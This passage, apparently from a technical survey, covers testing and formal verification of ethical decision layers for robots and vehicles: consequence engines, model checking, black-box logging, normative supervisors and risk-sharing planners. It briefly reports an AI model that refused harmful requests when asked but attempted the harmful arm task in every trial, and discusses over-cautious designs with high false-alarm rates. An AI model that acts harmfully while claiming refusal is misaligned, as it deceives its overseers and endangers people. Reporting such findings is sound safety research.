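On the physical robots, the engine cut the danger ratio by more than 90 per cent, but the journey took 61 per cent longer and covered 37 per cent more distance. The paper's text gives round figures of 50 and 30 per cent for these increases, which fall between the physical and simulated results. Even with the longer journey, the time spent too close to another robot fell from about 5 seconds per crossing to well under 1 second.

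The comparison favours the engine because its programmers gave it the 22-centimetre limit and the position of every robot. The reactive controller had neither, though it still avoided actual collisions. Giving the reactive controller the same limit and tracking data would have made the comparison fairer and shown how much of the improvement came from prediction.

The physical runs also show why simulated tests aren't enough. The reactive robot did about equally well in simulation and on the real floor, but the robot with the engine spent six times as large a share of its journey in danger on the real floor as it did in simulation. In the simulated runs, the same simulator produced both the engine's forecasts and the events it was forecasting, so the forecasts were unrealistically good.

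### What the proxies could not show

Together, these trials show that a consequence engine can run fast enough to change what a small robot does and can follow a ranking of priorities, and that prediction helps a robot keep its distance. They provide much less evidence about how often such a robot would save a person.

A rescue depends on detecting the hazard, predicting the person's path, choosing the right action and carrying it out in time. If each step independently worked 90 per cent of the time, the robot would succeed only 66 per cent of the time. The Bristol laboratory supplied the hazard's location and accurate position data, so its trials mostly tested the last two steps.

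The trials used proxies instead of real people, and every proxy gave way when the robot approached. The corridor was crowded but had no furniture to walk round or disappear behind. The programmers already knew about every hazard, so the trials could not test how the layer would respond to an unexpected one, such as a spilled drink or an open cellar door.

### Physical trials since 2025

Winfield wrote in July 2025 that no real-world ethical robots existed and that none seemed likely for some years. More recent physical trials have mostly tested whether robot arms refuse or interrupt harmful tasks. In *RoboSafe* (2025), a safety check stopped an arm from swinging a knife around and from throwing a wooden cube down at a figure lying below, in both cases after the arm had picked up the object. Two tasks can demonstrate the check but are too few to estimate its failure rate.

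*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) gives fuller numbers for an AI model controlling a low-cost arm. With no separate safety check, the model attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials and completed it in 4. The other 11 attempts failed because the arm was clumsy, so counting only completed harm would have made the model's decisions look safer than they were.

Work on competing claims has stayed in simulation. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) had a simulated robot choose between conflicting requests from ten invented users. The robot made the expected choice in all 90 cases. This confirms that the program follows the users' stated preferences, but the robot only had to enter one of two rooms and did not have to reach moving people in time.

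*Visual Proactivity* (2026) compared three ways for a mobile robot to navigate around human volunteers: reacting to them, anticipating their movements, and using its own movements to suggest a route. The volunteers walked freely among obstacles and did not know which method the robot was using. The study concerned comfort and cooperation, not rescue, but its design would also suit tests of an ethical layer.

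### A test plan for a builder

The builder should first check the measuring equipment. Blum and colleagues found that their tracking system's coordinates were rotated by about 3 degrees, which caused larger errors than the simulator did. Before running any tests, the builder should then write down the correct behaviour for each situation and freeze the software. The table gives a minimum set of situations.

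| Situation | Correct behaviour | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy walks towards the hazard | Intercept | Late or missed rescue |
| Same walk with the hazard removed | Carry on with the task | Robot blocks anyone who moves |
| Proxy passes 20, 40 or 80 cm from the hazard | Follow a limit agreed beforehand | Threshold too cautious or too lax |
| Proxy steps round the robot | Try another action | Model assumes that people give way |
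| Proxy stops, then sets off again | Stay or return | Robot leaves too early |
| Two proxies in equal danger | Commit to one, then help the other if possible | Dithering |
| Two proxies, and the chosen one turns away | Switch to the other | Robot chases someone who is safe |
| Unlisted hazard or new obstacle | Slow down, warn or call for help | Layer depends on a complete map |

To test how the layer handles two proxies with equal claims to rescue, the builder should start with both at the same distance, then move one closer by 5, 10 and 20 centimetres. The log for each run should include the number of changes of direction, the seconds lost to them and the number of proxies saved. A controller that always goes left is a useful baseline, because a layer that saves fewer proxies than this is wasting time. Repeating each arrangement in mirror image will show whether the layer favours one side.

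Each dangerous test situation needs a similar harmless one, to show how often the robot intervenes needlessly. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) pairs household tasks this way, for example by asking a robot to put a cup of coffee next to a laptop and then to put a cube there instead. The harmless cases matter because real danger is rare. If one passer-by in a thousand is in danger and the robot needlessly blocks 5 per cent of the rest, it will block about 50 people for each one it could save.

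The error rates of existing systems can be far higher than that. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* reports 324 false alarms among 1,497 acceptable task descriptions (22 per cent) and 419 misses among 1,285 unacceptable ones (33 per cent). The system was tested on written descriptions, so it did not have to sense its surroundings, which would make the task harder.

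Builders should report missed interventions as well as false alarms, since a robot that never intervenes has no false alarms. In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that watch video and decide when to step in. One assistant rarely spoke when it shouldn't have, but scored only 1 per cent on a measure that also penalises missed opportunities. Their own system, when given only a general role, made 0.18 unwanted responses a minute, far fewer than the 7.65 of its closest rival but still about 11 an hour.

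A robot that heads for the wrong person and slips has still made the wrong choice. *LEASH* (2026) uses a single "harm" label for both actual damage and situations likely to cause it, because judging how close a run came to damage is subjective. A builder with a tracking system can avoid this subjectivity by recording the chosen action, the closest distance and the final outcome separately.

If a robot succeeds in all n runs, the highest plausible failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

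| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Five perfect runs of a NAO experiment are thus compatible with a robot that fails almost half the time. A builder who can do only 300 physical runs should use simulation to find the situations where a failure would do the most harm, and concentrate the runs on those.

The builder should repeat the set of tests with the robot's own sensors, then with delayed data and with furniture that hides the proxy. Tests with volunteers come last, and a virtual hole is ideal for these because people can walk across it without getting hurt. The volunteers should agree beforehand to a robot getting in their way but should not know where the hole is, and somebody should stand by with a stop button. Some volunteers will walk round the robot or step over it, and the builder can use those reactions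 to correct the model of the person before running the whole set again.

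## Proving and recording what the layer decides

Even 299 perfect runs are compatible with a failure rate of 1 per cent, and each run tests only the situation the experimenters set up. Suppose a layer compares four actions, and each action may or may not lead to each of four outcomes: the person falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the person is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. Each action then has 16 possible sets of outcomes, so the four together have 16⁴, or 65,536. A laboratory running ten trials an hour, day and night, would need about nine months to try each combination once.

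Model checking tests the decision-making software on every possible input without moving a robot. A program called a model checker runs the software, and whenever new information could arrive, it picks one possible input and continues. When it reaches the end of a run, or a state it has seen before, it goes back to its most recent choice of input and tries another. It repeats this until no untried inputs remain, checking throughout that a stated property holds. If the property fails, the model checker reports the run in which it failed, called a counterexample.

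Dennis's *Verifiable Machine Ethics* illustrates the method with a robot that has two rules: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow a path if it believes there is one. Each belief can be present or absent, which gives four possible inputs. The model checker tries all four and tests whether the robot always tries to stop when it believes there is an obstacle. The input that needs the most care is the one in which the robot believes there is both an obstacle and a path, since both rules then apply.

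A belief here is an entry in the program's memory, and it can be wrong. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) applies the method to a robot that searches a grid for a person. The study proved that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. A robot with a broken camera could satisfy this property even if it drove past the person without detecting her.

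### The consequence engine on a grid

Dennis and colleagues used model checking on the 2014 consequence engine. They first rewrote it as a declarative program containing little more than the priority ordering and the severity scores. The program defines what counts as a better outcome, and an interpreter handles the steps of the comparison.

The researchers then placed the engine in a 5 by 5 grid with a hole, a goal, a robot and two people, h1 and h2. At each time step, each person has a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The robot can reach any square in one step, but it travels in a straight line and falls into the hole if its path crosses it. They added two signals that the model checker could read but that had no effect on the robot. One showed that a person was in danger, and the other that the robot had a safe path to that person.

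For h1, they proved the following property, and they proved the same for h2:

□((B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) → □¬B(r, h1(hole)))

The box □ means "at every moment from now on", and B(r, p) means that robot r believes p. The other symbols stand for "and" (∧), "if … then" (→) and "not" (¬). In words, if the robot ever believes that h1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it will never afterwards believe that she has fallen into the hole.

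A stronger property would be that nobody ever falls, where ∨ means "or":

□¬(B(r, h1(hole)) ∨ B(r, h2(hole)))

Nobody could prove this, because it is false in the grid world. In one counterexample, h2 is beside the hole and will fall in on her next step. The robot is on the opposite side of the hole, so moving straight towards her would take it into the hole first.

To find out how often people fall, Dennis and colleagues exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In the model, h1 never falls and h2 falls with a probability of 0.71875, or 23/32. This figure is exact because PRISM adds up the probabilities of all the possible runs in which h2 falls instead of estimating from a sample.

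The robot's own first move causes most of these falls. The robot cannot tell that anyone is in danger until somebody takes a step, so it first heads for its goal. It always moves to the far corner, which is one of the closest points to the goal that it can reach safely. From there, the hole lies between the robot and h2. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have been different if the robot had picked at random among safe points equally close to the goal.

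The engine followed its priorities throughout, since moving to the corner harmed nobody at the time. But it evaluates one action at a time, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot predict when a harmless action will leave it with only bad options later. Simulating two moves in a row could have revealed the problem, but on this grid the engine would have had to compare up to 625 pairs of moves instead of 25 single moves.

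The 72 per cent figure is not a prediction for the physical robot. The e-puck often saved neither proxy in the laboratory, whereas h1 always survives in the grid world. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crudeness of the grid. The simulated robot can cross the whole arena in one step, so it completes every move before it decides again and can't lose time by turning back halfway.

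### The engine on its own

The results above depend on where the hole, the goal and the people are. To check the ranking alone, the researchers removed the grid and gave the engine four abstract actions, a1 to a4. The model checker assigned each action every combination of the four outcomes, which produced the 65,536 cases counted earlier. The engine stored its predictions and its selection as beliefs so the model checker could read them.

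The first property they proved was:

□((B(ce, sel(a1)) ∧ B(ce, outcome(a1, human(hole)))) → (B(ce, outcome(a2, human(hole))) ∧ B(ce, outcome(a3, human(hole))) ∧ B(ce, outcome(a4, human(hole)))))

Here ce is the consequence engine, and sel(a1) means that it has selected action a1. The engine therefore selects an action that drops the person into the hole only if every other action would do the same. Another proof shows that if the selected action puts the robot in the hole, every other action either puts the person or the robot in the hole or involves the person in a collision.

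Such a check can catch small mistakes with serious effects. If a programmer typed 40 instead of 4 as the value for a collision, the engine would select letting a person fall, which has a value of 10, over bumping into her. The model checker would find a case in which the engine selected the fall although another action avoided it. If the programmer typed 9, the first property would still hold, because a collision would still rank below a fall.

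On their project blog, Dennis and colleagues called the work "only preliminary" and described the isolated test as a very abstract scenario. That test still gives the more general of the two results, because its result holds for any arrangement of people and holes that the four outcomes can describe.

### What a correct ranking leaves open

The proof of the isolated engine covers the step from predictions to a choice. It does not show that the predictions are accurate or that the priorities are good. For example, the simulation might predict that if the robot turns right, it will bump into a person but stop them from falling into a hole. The engine then correctly chooses to turn right. If the person steps around the robot and falls in anyway, every property proved about the engine still holds.

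| Fault | Example at the hole | Does the proof reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking code | A collision counts as worse than a fall | Yes |
| Prediction | The person steps round the robot | No |
| Candidate list | No action blocks her path | No |
| Priorities | The program puts the robot before the person | Only if the property states the right order |

Bremner and colleagues accept this limit. They argue that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, but that one can prove it acts "for the right reasons". This is a substantial assurance about the software, but someone could still fall because of a bad forecast.

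Dennis asks what remains to prove once the people affected have approved a robot's rules. One answer is that the code always chooses the least bad option under those rules. Developers can also check the code against overriding safety or legal requirements, and test whether it makes the choice people expect in particular scenarios.

The smart home that did not try to evacuate people during a fire shows why the additional checks matter. It applied its ethical rule correctly, so a proof that it followed the rule would have succeeded. Checking a requirement that the home attempt an evacuation whenever there is a fire would have exposed the problem, but only if someone had thought to include that requirement.

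### A reasoner built for checking

In the 2015 study, the researchers rewrote the engine by hand in a special language, so a proof about the new version might not apply to the program on the robot. To reduce this risk, Bremner and colleagues wrote the ethical decision module in Python, the language of the surrounding software, using BDIPython, their own library for BDI agents. They also wrote a translator that automatically turns the module's rules into a model that the model checker Agent Java Pathfinder (AJPF) can run. The 2015 study had also used AJPF, which Dennis (2024) documents in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024*.

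The module stores its beliefs as named entries, such as "danger_close" or a list of available tasks. Each rule has a guard, which is a condition on the beliefs, and a body of actions to take when the guard is true. On every cycle, the module updates its beliefs and runs the first rule whose guard is true. BDI agents normally have goals as well, but this module needs none because it only chooses among tasks.

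If every task from the controller would leave the person too close to danger, the module adds the belief that it needs proactive tasks, which triggers a rule that calls the planner. The planner proposes three points on the person's predicted path. The first is the earliest point where the robot could intercept her, and the other two are evenly spaced further along. The simulation also tests these points, and they join the controller's tasks on the list.

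The planner uses a procedure written by hand for this one experiment. Bremner and colleagues concede that it does not generalise well and probably does not find the best plan even in their own arena. They suggest that a future version could use machine learning to search the possible plans.

Two other rules choose a task. They compare the tasks in pairs, using a strict priority ordering of four tests:

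1. The better task keeps the person further from danger.
2. The better task takes the robot closer to where it is supposed to go.
3. The better task keeps the robot further from danger.
4. If danger is close, the better task involves less walking. Otherwise, it gives the robot longer to wait at the interception point.

The first three tests correspond to Asimov's laws, and the second applies when a person has given an order. The fourth is a practical addition, because every step carries some risk that the robot will fall and a longer wait leaves more room for errors in the forecast. The module chooses a task only if it beats every other task on the list.

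Each of the first three tests has a threshold for what is good enough, and two tasks that both meet it count as equal. In most of the experiments, the threshold for the person's distance from danger was 1.5 metres. A task that leaves her 1.4 metres away beats one that leaves her 1.2 metres away, but 2.5 metres is no better than 1.6. Without the threshold, a robot would disobey an order if doing so kept somebody who was already far from danger a single centimetre farther away.

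Setting a threshold is also an ethical decision. Bremner and colleagues point out that a high threshold for the robot's own danger would make it more inclined to protect itself. They consider this acceptable because each threshold has a label and a clear role, so people can see its effect.

In the rescue experiment without an order, the robot's first decision was among five candidates:

| Candidate | Person stays beyond the danger threshold? | Result |
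|---|---|---|
| Dangerous object | No | Rejected |
| Safe object | No | Rejected |
| First interception point | Yes | Chosen, because the robot stays further from danger |
| Second interception point | Yes | Rejected, because the robot goes closer to danger |
| Third interception point | No | Rejected |

Both successful interception points would put the robot inside its own danger threshold, so it risked harm to stop the proxy. The robot walked at about 4 centimetres a second, about twice as fast as the proxy. In Vanderelst and Winfield's trials, the robot was more than two and a half times as fast as the proxy, so this was a slightly harder test of the interception.

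### Proving that the module follows the laws

Bremner and colleagues checked the version of the module that applies when a person has given an order. They stated each of Asimov's laws as a property of any choice of task 1 over task 2:

| Law | What must be true when the module chooses task 1 |
|---|---|
| First | Task 2 is not better for the person |
| Second | If task 2 follows the order better, it is worse for the person |
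| Third | If task 2 is safer for the robot, it is worse for the person or follows the order less well |

A module that never chose anything would satisfy all three properties, so the researchers added a fourth: the module must eventually choose some task.

With two tasks, AJPF proved each of the three laws in under a minute on a desktop computer, after exploring 1,192 states. With three tasks, the researchers stopped the check after a week. They had let AJPF supply any pattern of comparisons, including circular ones in which no task is best. These circular patterns also made the fourth property fail quickly.

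Bremner and colleagues then ruled out circular comparisons and proved all four properties for three tasks. Checking each of the three laws took between 64 and 76 hours and covered 1,708,076 states. The restriction is reasonable because comparisons of real distances cannot be circular. They argue this informally in a supplement to the paper, assuming that no two tasks ever have exactly the same distance or time. If two tasks tied on every test, neither would beat the other and the module could fail to choose. Exact ties should be rare with measured positions, and a programmer could break them by choosing the lower-numbered task.

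Bremner and colleagues describe a method that turns the same assumptions into both inputs for the model checker and a monitor that runs alongside the robot's software. If an assumption turns out to be false while the robot is working, the proof no longer covers the robot's situation, and the monitor can react.

The rescue experiment compared five tasks, some from the controller and some from the planner. Bremner and colleagues consider it sufficient to check three because the planner adds three, but that count leaves out the controller's tasks. Checking five directly would be far harder. Each pair of tasks can have three results on each of the first three tests, which gives 27 combinations per pair. Three tasks form three pairs, with 19,683 combinations in total, while five form ten pairs, with about 200 trillion. Ruling out impossible patterns reduces these numbers, but not enough to make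 checking five tasks easy.

A short argument covers most of the missing cases. The module chooses a task only if that task beats each of the others in a one-to-one comparison, so adding a fourth or fifth task cannot make the module prefer the wrong task in any pair. This assumes that the code goes through five tasks as reliably as three, which ordinary tests can check.

A larger gap is that the model checker never ran the code that compares tasks using distances and thresholds. It supplied the result of each comparison itself, such as "task 1 is better for the person". If a programmer reversed a sign in the comparison code, the module would treat the most dangerous task as the safest and lead people towards danger while still satisfying all four properties. The translator leaves another gap, because AJPF checks a model of the Python program rather than the program itself. Bremner and colleagues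 recommend a tool that would check Python directly.

A property can also hold only because its condition never occurs. In Bremner and colleagues' manuscript, the formula for the third law begins with the condition that task 2 is better for the person, although the explanation beside it refers to the robot's safety. The module never chooses task 1 in that case, so the printed formula would hold even if the module ignored the robot's safety. The 2015 grid formula has a similar slip. As bracketed in the paper, its condition requires the person to be in danger at every moment of the run, but nobody is in danger at the start. In her slides, Dennis gives the intended meaning, which depends on the robot having a safe path when a person is in danger.

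These may just be printing errors. Bremner and colleagues put their verification files in a public archive, where others can see which formulas they ran. Builders can guard against the problem by deliberately breaking the program, for example by swapping the second and third tests, and confirming that a property then fails.

Bremner and colleagues believe theirs is the first formally verified ethical robot, and they tested it in a simple laboratory scenario. Their proof covers only how one module chooses among two or three tasks when it has an order. It leaves out sensing, simulation and movement, which they tested on the robot in just five situations.

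### The ethical black box

A proof applies before anything happens. After an accident, investigators need to know what the robot believed and why it acted as it did. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an ethical black box, the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, and Bremner and colleagues built one into their layer. It records:

- the positions of the robot, the person and the objects
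- each task the layer considered
- the predicted results of each task
- the module's beliefs on each cycle
- the rule that ran and the comparisons behind the choice
- the task sent to the robot's controller

Every entry has a time stamp, so investigators can reconstruct a particular moment. Bremner and colleagues used the logs to explain the robot's decisions in all five experiments, including the choice among five candidates described above.

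Sensor readings alone would show where everybody was but not why the robot chose one action over another. The log is readable because the module uses named beliefs and explicit rules. An investigator would struggle to work out reasons from a log of a neural network's internal numbers.

Suppose a robot stands by while a person walks into a hazard, and investigators have both its log and footage from a security camera. They can work through the decision in order:

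| What investigators find | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| The logged position is a metre away from the one on camera | Sensing |
| The position is right, but the robot predicted that she would stop | Model of the person |
| The prediction is right, but no task would have blocked her path | Planner |
| A good task was available, but the log shows it as worse for her | Thresholds or comparison code |
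| The comparisons are right, but the module chose another task | Ranking rules |

Model checking is meant to rule out only the last of these faults. The investigators need the camera to detect the first, because the log records the data the robot acted on. If the sensors were wrong, the log will contain the same error and the decision may look reasonable.

Some modern vehicles already have data recorders, but Bremner and colleagues report that manufacturers have let only their own experts see the data. They argue that outsiders should be able to examine an ethical black box, and that this access matters more than a company's fear of liability.

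## Judging by rules, learned cases or shared risk

A proof can show that a layer follows its ranking, but the Bristol rankings cover only danger, obedience and practical matters such as progress on the task. They do not penalize a safe action for breaking a promise.

Suppose a home robot is carrying laundry to a cupboard. The short route goes through a woman's bedroom and the long one goes along the hall. The robot has promised her that it will stay out of the bedroom until nine, and it is half past eight. Nobody would get hurt on either route, so a consequence engine with a strict priority ordering gives both a severity of 0. The controller then breaks the tie by choosing the faster route, through the bedroom.

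An engineer could add "broken promise" to the list of outcomes, with a severity of 2, for example. But the simulation could not predict that outcome, because it models only future events, and the promise was made in the past. The layer would need a record of the robot's promises. It would also have to account for the fact that the woman can release the robot from a promise, and that a cry for help changes what the robot should do.

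### Filtering a learned controller with rules

Rules can express such conditions directly. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) describes a normative supervisor for programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward (reinforcement learning). The supervisor keeps ethical rules in a separate module. If engineers built the rules into the training instead, the program's reasons would be hard to read, and it would need retraining whenever the rules changed.

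Its rules are defeasible, meaning that a stronger rule or an exception can override them. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* gives an example from traffic law:

| Norm | Type |
|---|---|
| Do not proceed at a red light | Prohibition |
| Turning right counts as proceeding | Definition |
| You may turn right at a red light if it is safe | Permission that overrides the prohibition |
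| Moving within 1 metre of another object counts as unsafe | Definition |

Suppose a car is waiting at a red light with a cyclist nearby. Turning right counts as proceeding, so the prohibition applies. If the turn would keep the car 2 metres from the cyclist, the permission overrides the prohibition and the car may turn. If the turn would bring the car within 80 centimetres, it counts as unsafe, so the permission does not apply and the car must wait.

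The supervisor makes each decision in four steps:

1. It translates the current situation into facts and combines them with the norms.
2. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from rules, works out which actions the norms forbid. To prove a prohibition, it needs a rule in favour and has to show that every rule against it either does not apply or loses to a stronger one.
3. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the learned controller picks the best of the rest.
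4. If no action complies, the supervisor scores each one by how much of the rule set it violates and recommends the least bad.

The supervisor can also handle obligations that apply only after a violation. If the robot does enter the bedroom, for example, a rule could require it to switch off its camera and tell the woman. Neufeld and colleagues contrast this with shielding, a method that blocks unsafe actions using a specification in temporal logic. They argue that this logic cannot properly represent such obligations. Engineers compute a shield before the program starts, but they can change the supervisor's norms while the program is running.

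Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man, not on a robot. A "vegan" set of norms forbade Pac-Man from eating ghosts, although eating them earns points, and a "vegetarian" set let him eat only one of the ghosts. Other sets made it harder to win, added permissions, or included an obligation that took effect after a violation. The researchers judged the tests successful, but some violations still occurred. The supervisor's log showed that these violations were unavoidable by the time they happened, and the researchers used it to write further norms to prevent them. Like the consequence engine on the grid, the supervisor checks only one action at a time.

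Other researchers build the norms into the training. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) mentions respect for private spaces as one possible norm, and uses a logic that can express how likely an outcome is. Another method, the normative restraining bolt, penalises the learning program each time it violates a norm. According to AIhub, engineers have to retrain the program whenever the norms change.

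In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) extend restraining bolts to neural networks, again using Pac-Man. They also identify a weakness of strict priority. If every action carries some risk of violating the top norm, the program will ignore its task and all its other norms in order to reduce that risk even slightly. A delivery robot in a busy corridor, for example, might never move, because moving always adds a small risk of bumping into someone. Their version lets a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a marginal loss on a higher one. They acknowledge that their method needs a list of what is true in each situation, which is a strong assumption outside a game.

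### Learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts

People may agree about a case without being able to state the rule behind their verdict. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, designed a system called GenEth to work out a principle from ethicists' verdicts on cases. They later applied it to robots that care for older people.

As Dennis and Fisher describe it, GenEth represents an action by its scores on ethical features, such as harm or privacy. Each feature comes with a duty to minimise or maximise it. To compare two actions, the system subtracts one set of scores from the other. The differences give a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Machine learning uses the ethicists' verdicts to divide this space into regions, each of which determines which action to prefer.

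For example, a robot might have to decide whether to tell an overseer that a patient has missed her medicine. Compared with keeping quiet, telling the overseer scores 3 points worse for the patient's privacy but 2 points better for her safety. If the ethicists' verdicts put this combination in a region that favours safety, the robot reports the missed dose. It can explain its decision by giving the score differences and the part of the principle that applied.

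Regions can express more than a weighted sum can, but they can also produce circular preferences. Suppose the learned principle is to choose the safer action if it is safer by at least 2 points, and otherwise to choose the more private one. The robot has three options, and higher scores are better:

| Action | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Call a nurse | 2 | 0 |
| Phone a relative | 1 | 1 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 2 |

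Phoning a relative beats calling a nurse, because it is more private and only 1 point less safe. Saying nothing beats phoning a relative for the same reason. But calling a nurse beats saying nothing, because it is 2 points safer. Each verdict is reasonable on its own, but together they form a circle, so the robot has no best option. A builder should therefore check a learned principle for such circles before using it to choose among more than two actions.

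The Andersons first used GenEth on its own to record medical ethicists' decisions about scenarios written by hand. They and Vincent Berenz later connected it to a simulator for NAO robots. The simulated robot chose among six actions, including charging itself, reminding a patient to take medicine and notifying an overseer of a problem. The ethical features included honouring commitments, respecting autonomy and minimising harm.

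Dennis and Fisher give no success rate for these trials. Like Arkin's governor, GenEth relied on simple methods of gathering evidence or on information supplied in advance. A robot in a real home would have to work out for itself how much an action intrudes on someone's privacy. If it got that wrong, it could choose the wrong action even when following a principle that matched every ethicist's verdict.

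### Sharing risk on the road

An automated car can't drive without some risk. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) therefore focuses on how the car distributes risk among road users. It defines a person's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The harm depends mainly on how suddenly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, this change is:

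Δv = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres a second hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres a second and the car's by about 0.5. An S-shaped curve, based on US crash records, converts the change in speed into a harm score, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The model leaves out age, gender and damage to property.

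The planner combines four ethical principles, each with its own cost term:

| Principle | Cost term |
|---|---|
| Minimise overall risk | J_B = average risk per road user |
| Treat people equally | J_E = average difference in risk between two road users |
| Protect the worst-off | J_M = greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1 |
| Consider responsibility | J_R = sum of each person's risk × their share of responsibility |

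The total cost of the risk is:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The weights w determine how much each principle counts. (The printed formula repeats J_B as its last term, which would cancel the first, but the text makes clear that it should be J_R.)

At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths and sorts them into four levels of validity. It uses a path that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk only if no better path exists. For example, the car stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would exceed the limit. Among valid paths, the planner chooses the one with the best total score for risk, comfort and travel time. If no path is valid, it chooses based on risk alone.

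Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist and an oncoming vehicle makes it risky to leave a wide gap. The risks in this example are invented and expressed in percentage points. The worst possible harm is the same on every path and nobody is to blame, so only J_B and J_E matter, each with a weight of 1.

| Path | Car's risk | Cyclist's risk | J_B | J_E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
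| Wide gap | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wide gap with better timing | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

A selfish planner would accept the narrow gap, which puts the car at only 1 point of risk. The ethical planner rejects it because of the danger to the cyclist. But the ethical planner prefers the second path to the third, although the third is safer for the car and no worse for the cyclist, because the equality term favours raising the car's risk to match the cyclist's. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. An engineer can avoid it here by making w_E less than half of w_B. With w_E at 0.4, for example, the second path has a total penalty of 2 and the third 1.9.

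The responsibility term, J_R, reduces the weight of risks to people who caused the danger, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road. As printed, the formula can reward the planner for increasing such a person's risk without any benefit, although Geisslinger and colleagues say the planner will never try to do this. The problem arises because the formula divides J_B by the number of road users but not J_R. With four road users and a pedestrian who is 50 per cent responsible, each extra point of risk to her adds 0.25 to J_B and 0.5 to J_R, so J_B minus J_R falls as her risk rises. Dividing J_R by the number of road users as well would correct this.

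Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded from real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They gave equal weight to all the principles they tested, which made the equality term strong enough to cause levelling down. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

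| Road users | Highest risks under the ethical planner, compared with the selfish one |
|---|---|
| The automated car | Similar |
| All other road users | Lower |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Much lower |

These results cover the 100 highest risks for each group, since most of the others were close to zero. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car. The harm from simulated accidents broadly followed the same pattern, but for other road users as a whole it was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this mismatch with the risk results partly to the small number of accidents and partly to inaccuracies in the risk model. The evidence is therefore stronger for a shift in predicted risk than for a reduction in injuries.

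The tests did not involve a real car. Geisslinger and colleagues also leave the final weights and the maximum acceptable risk to public agreement. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) makes another choice explicit by letting the planner switch between road users when deciding whose risk to minimise.

### Combining neural networks with explicit reasons

Neuro-symbolic designs combine neural networks with explicit rules. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that separates moral reasoning from pursuing a task. A Moral Module works out which kinds of action are permissible, and a Decision-Making Module, which can be a neural network, picks the most useful action of those kinds. A Guard checks the action before the system carries it out. A Moral Advisor, who may be a person or a committee,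 corrects mistakes and gives a reason for each correction.

The Moral Module stores reasons as defeasible rules with priorities. Jahn and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary AI therapist that starts with two rules, to protect private information and, with higher priority, to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient then writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The patient's location is private and the patient has expressed no wish, so only the privacy rule applies. The system can't tell the emergency services where the patient is, so it does nothing.

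The Moral Advisor objects that the system should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The Moral Module adds this as a new rule and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only one that applied in this case. If the patient later sends the same message but asks the system not to intervene, the new rule conflicts with the rule about following wishes, and neither has priority. The Moral Module then permits both options and leaves the choice to the Decision-Making Module.

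The example shows how people can correct the system's reasoning, but it exposes two weaknesses. The system learned to report the danger only after failing to do so, too late for the first patient. In the second case, the part of the system that pursues the task makes the moral choice, although the architecture is meant to keep the two apart. Setting a priority between the rules beforehand would avoid this.

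Jahn and colleagues have not tested GRACE on a robot. They cite two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and plan to evaluate a full version.

The neuro-symbolic governor for robot arms mentioned earlier has a much simpler symbolic part, a fixed limit on a risk score. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* calculates the score from a neural network's estimate of whether a task is acceptable:

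risk = 0.6 × probability of "unsafe" + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

Uncertainty is 1 minus the higher of the two probabilities, and variance measures how far apart they are. With only two labels, the score always rises when the probability of "unsafe" rises. The governor would therefore make the same decisions if it compared that probability alone with a suitable limit.

The network learned from written examples that people had labelled as morally acceptable or unacceptable. During training, its error on those examples fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05, but its error on new examples rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75. The network was memorising the training examples instead of learning to judge new ones. The study reports no results from a physical robot arm.

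### Adding up deviations over time

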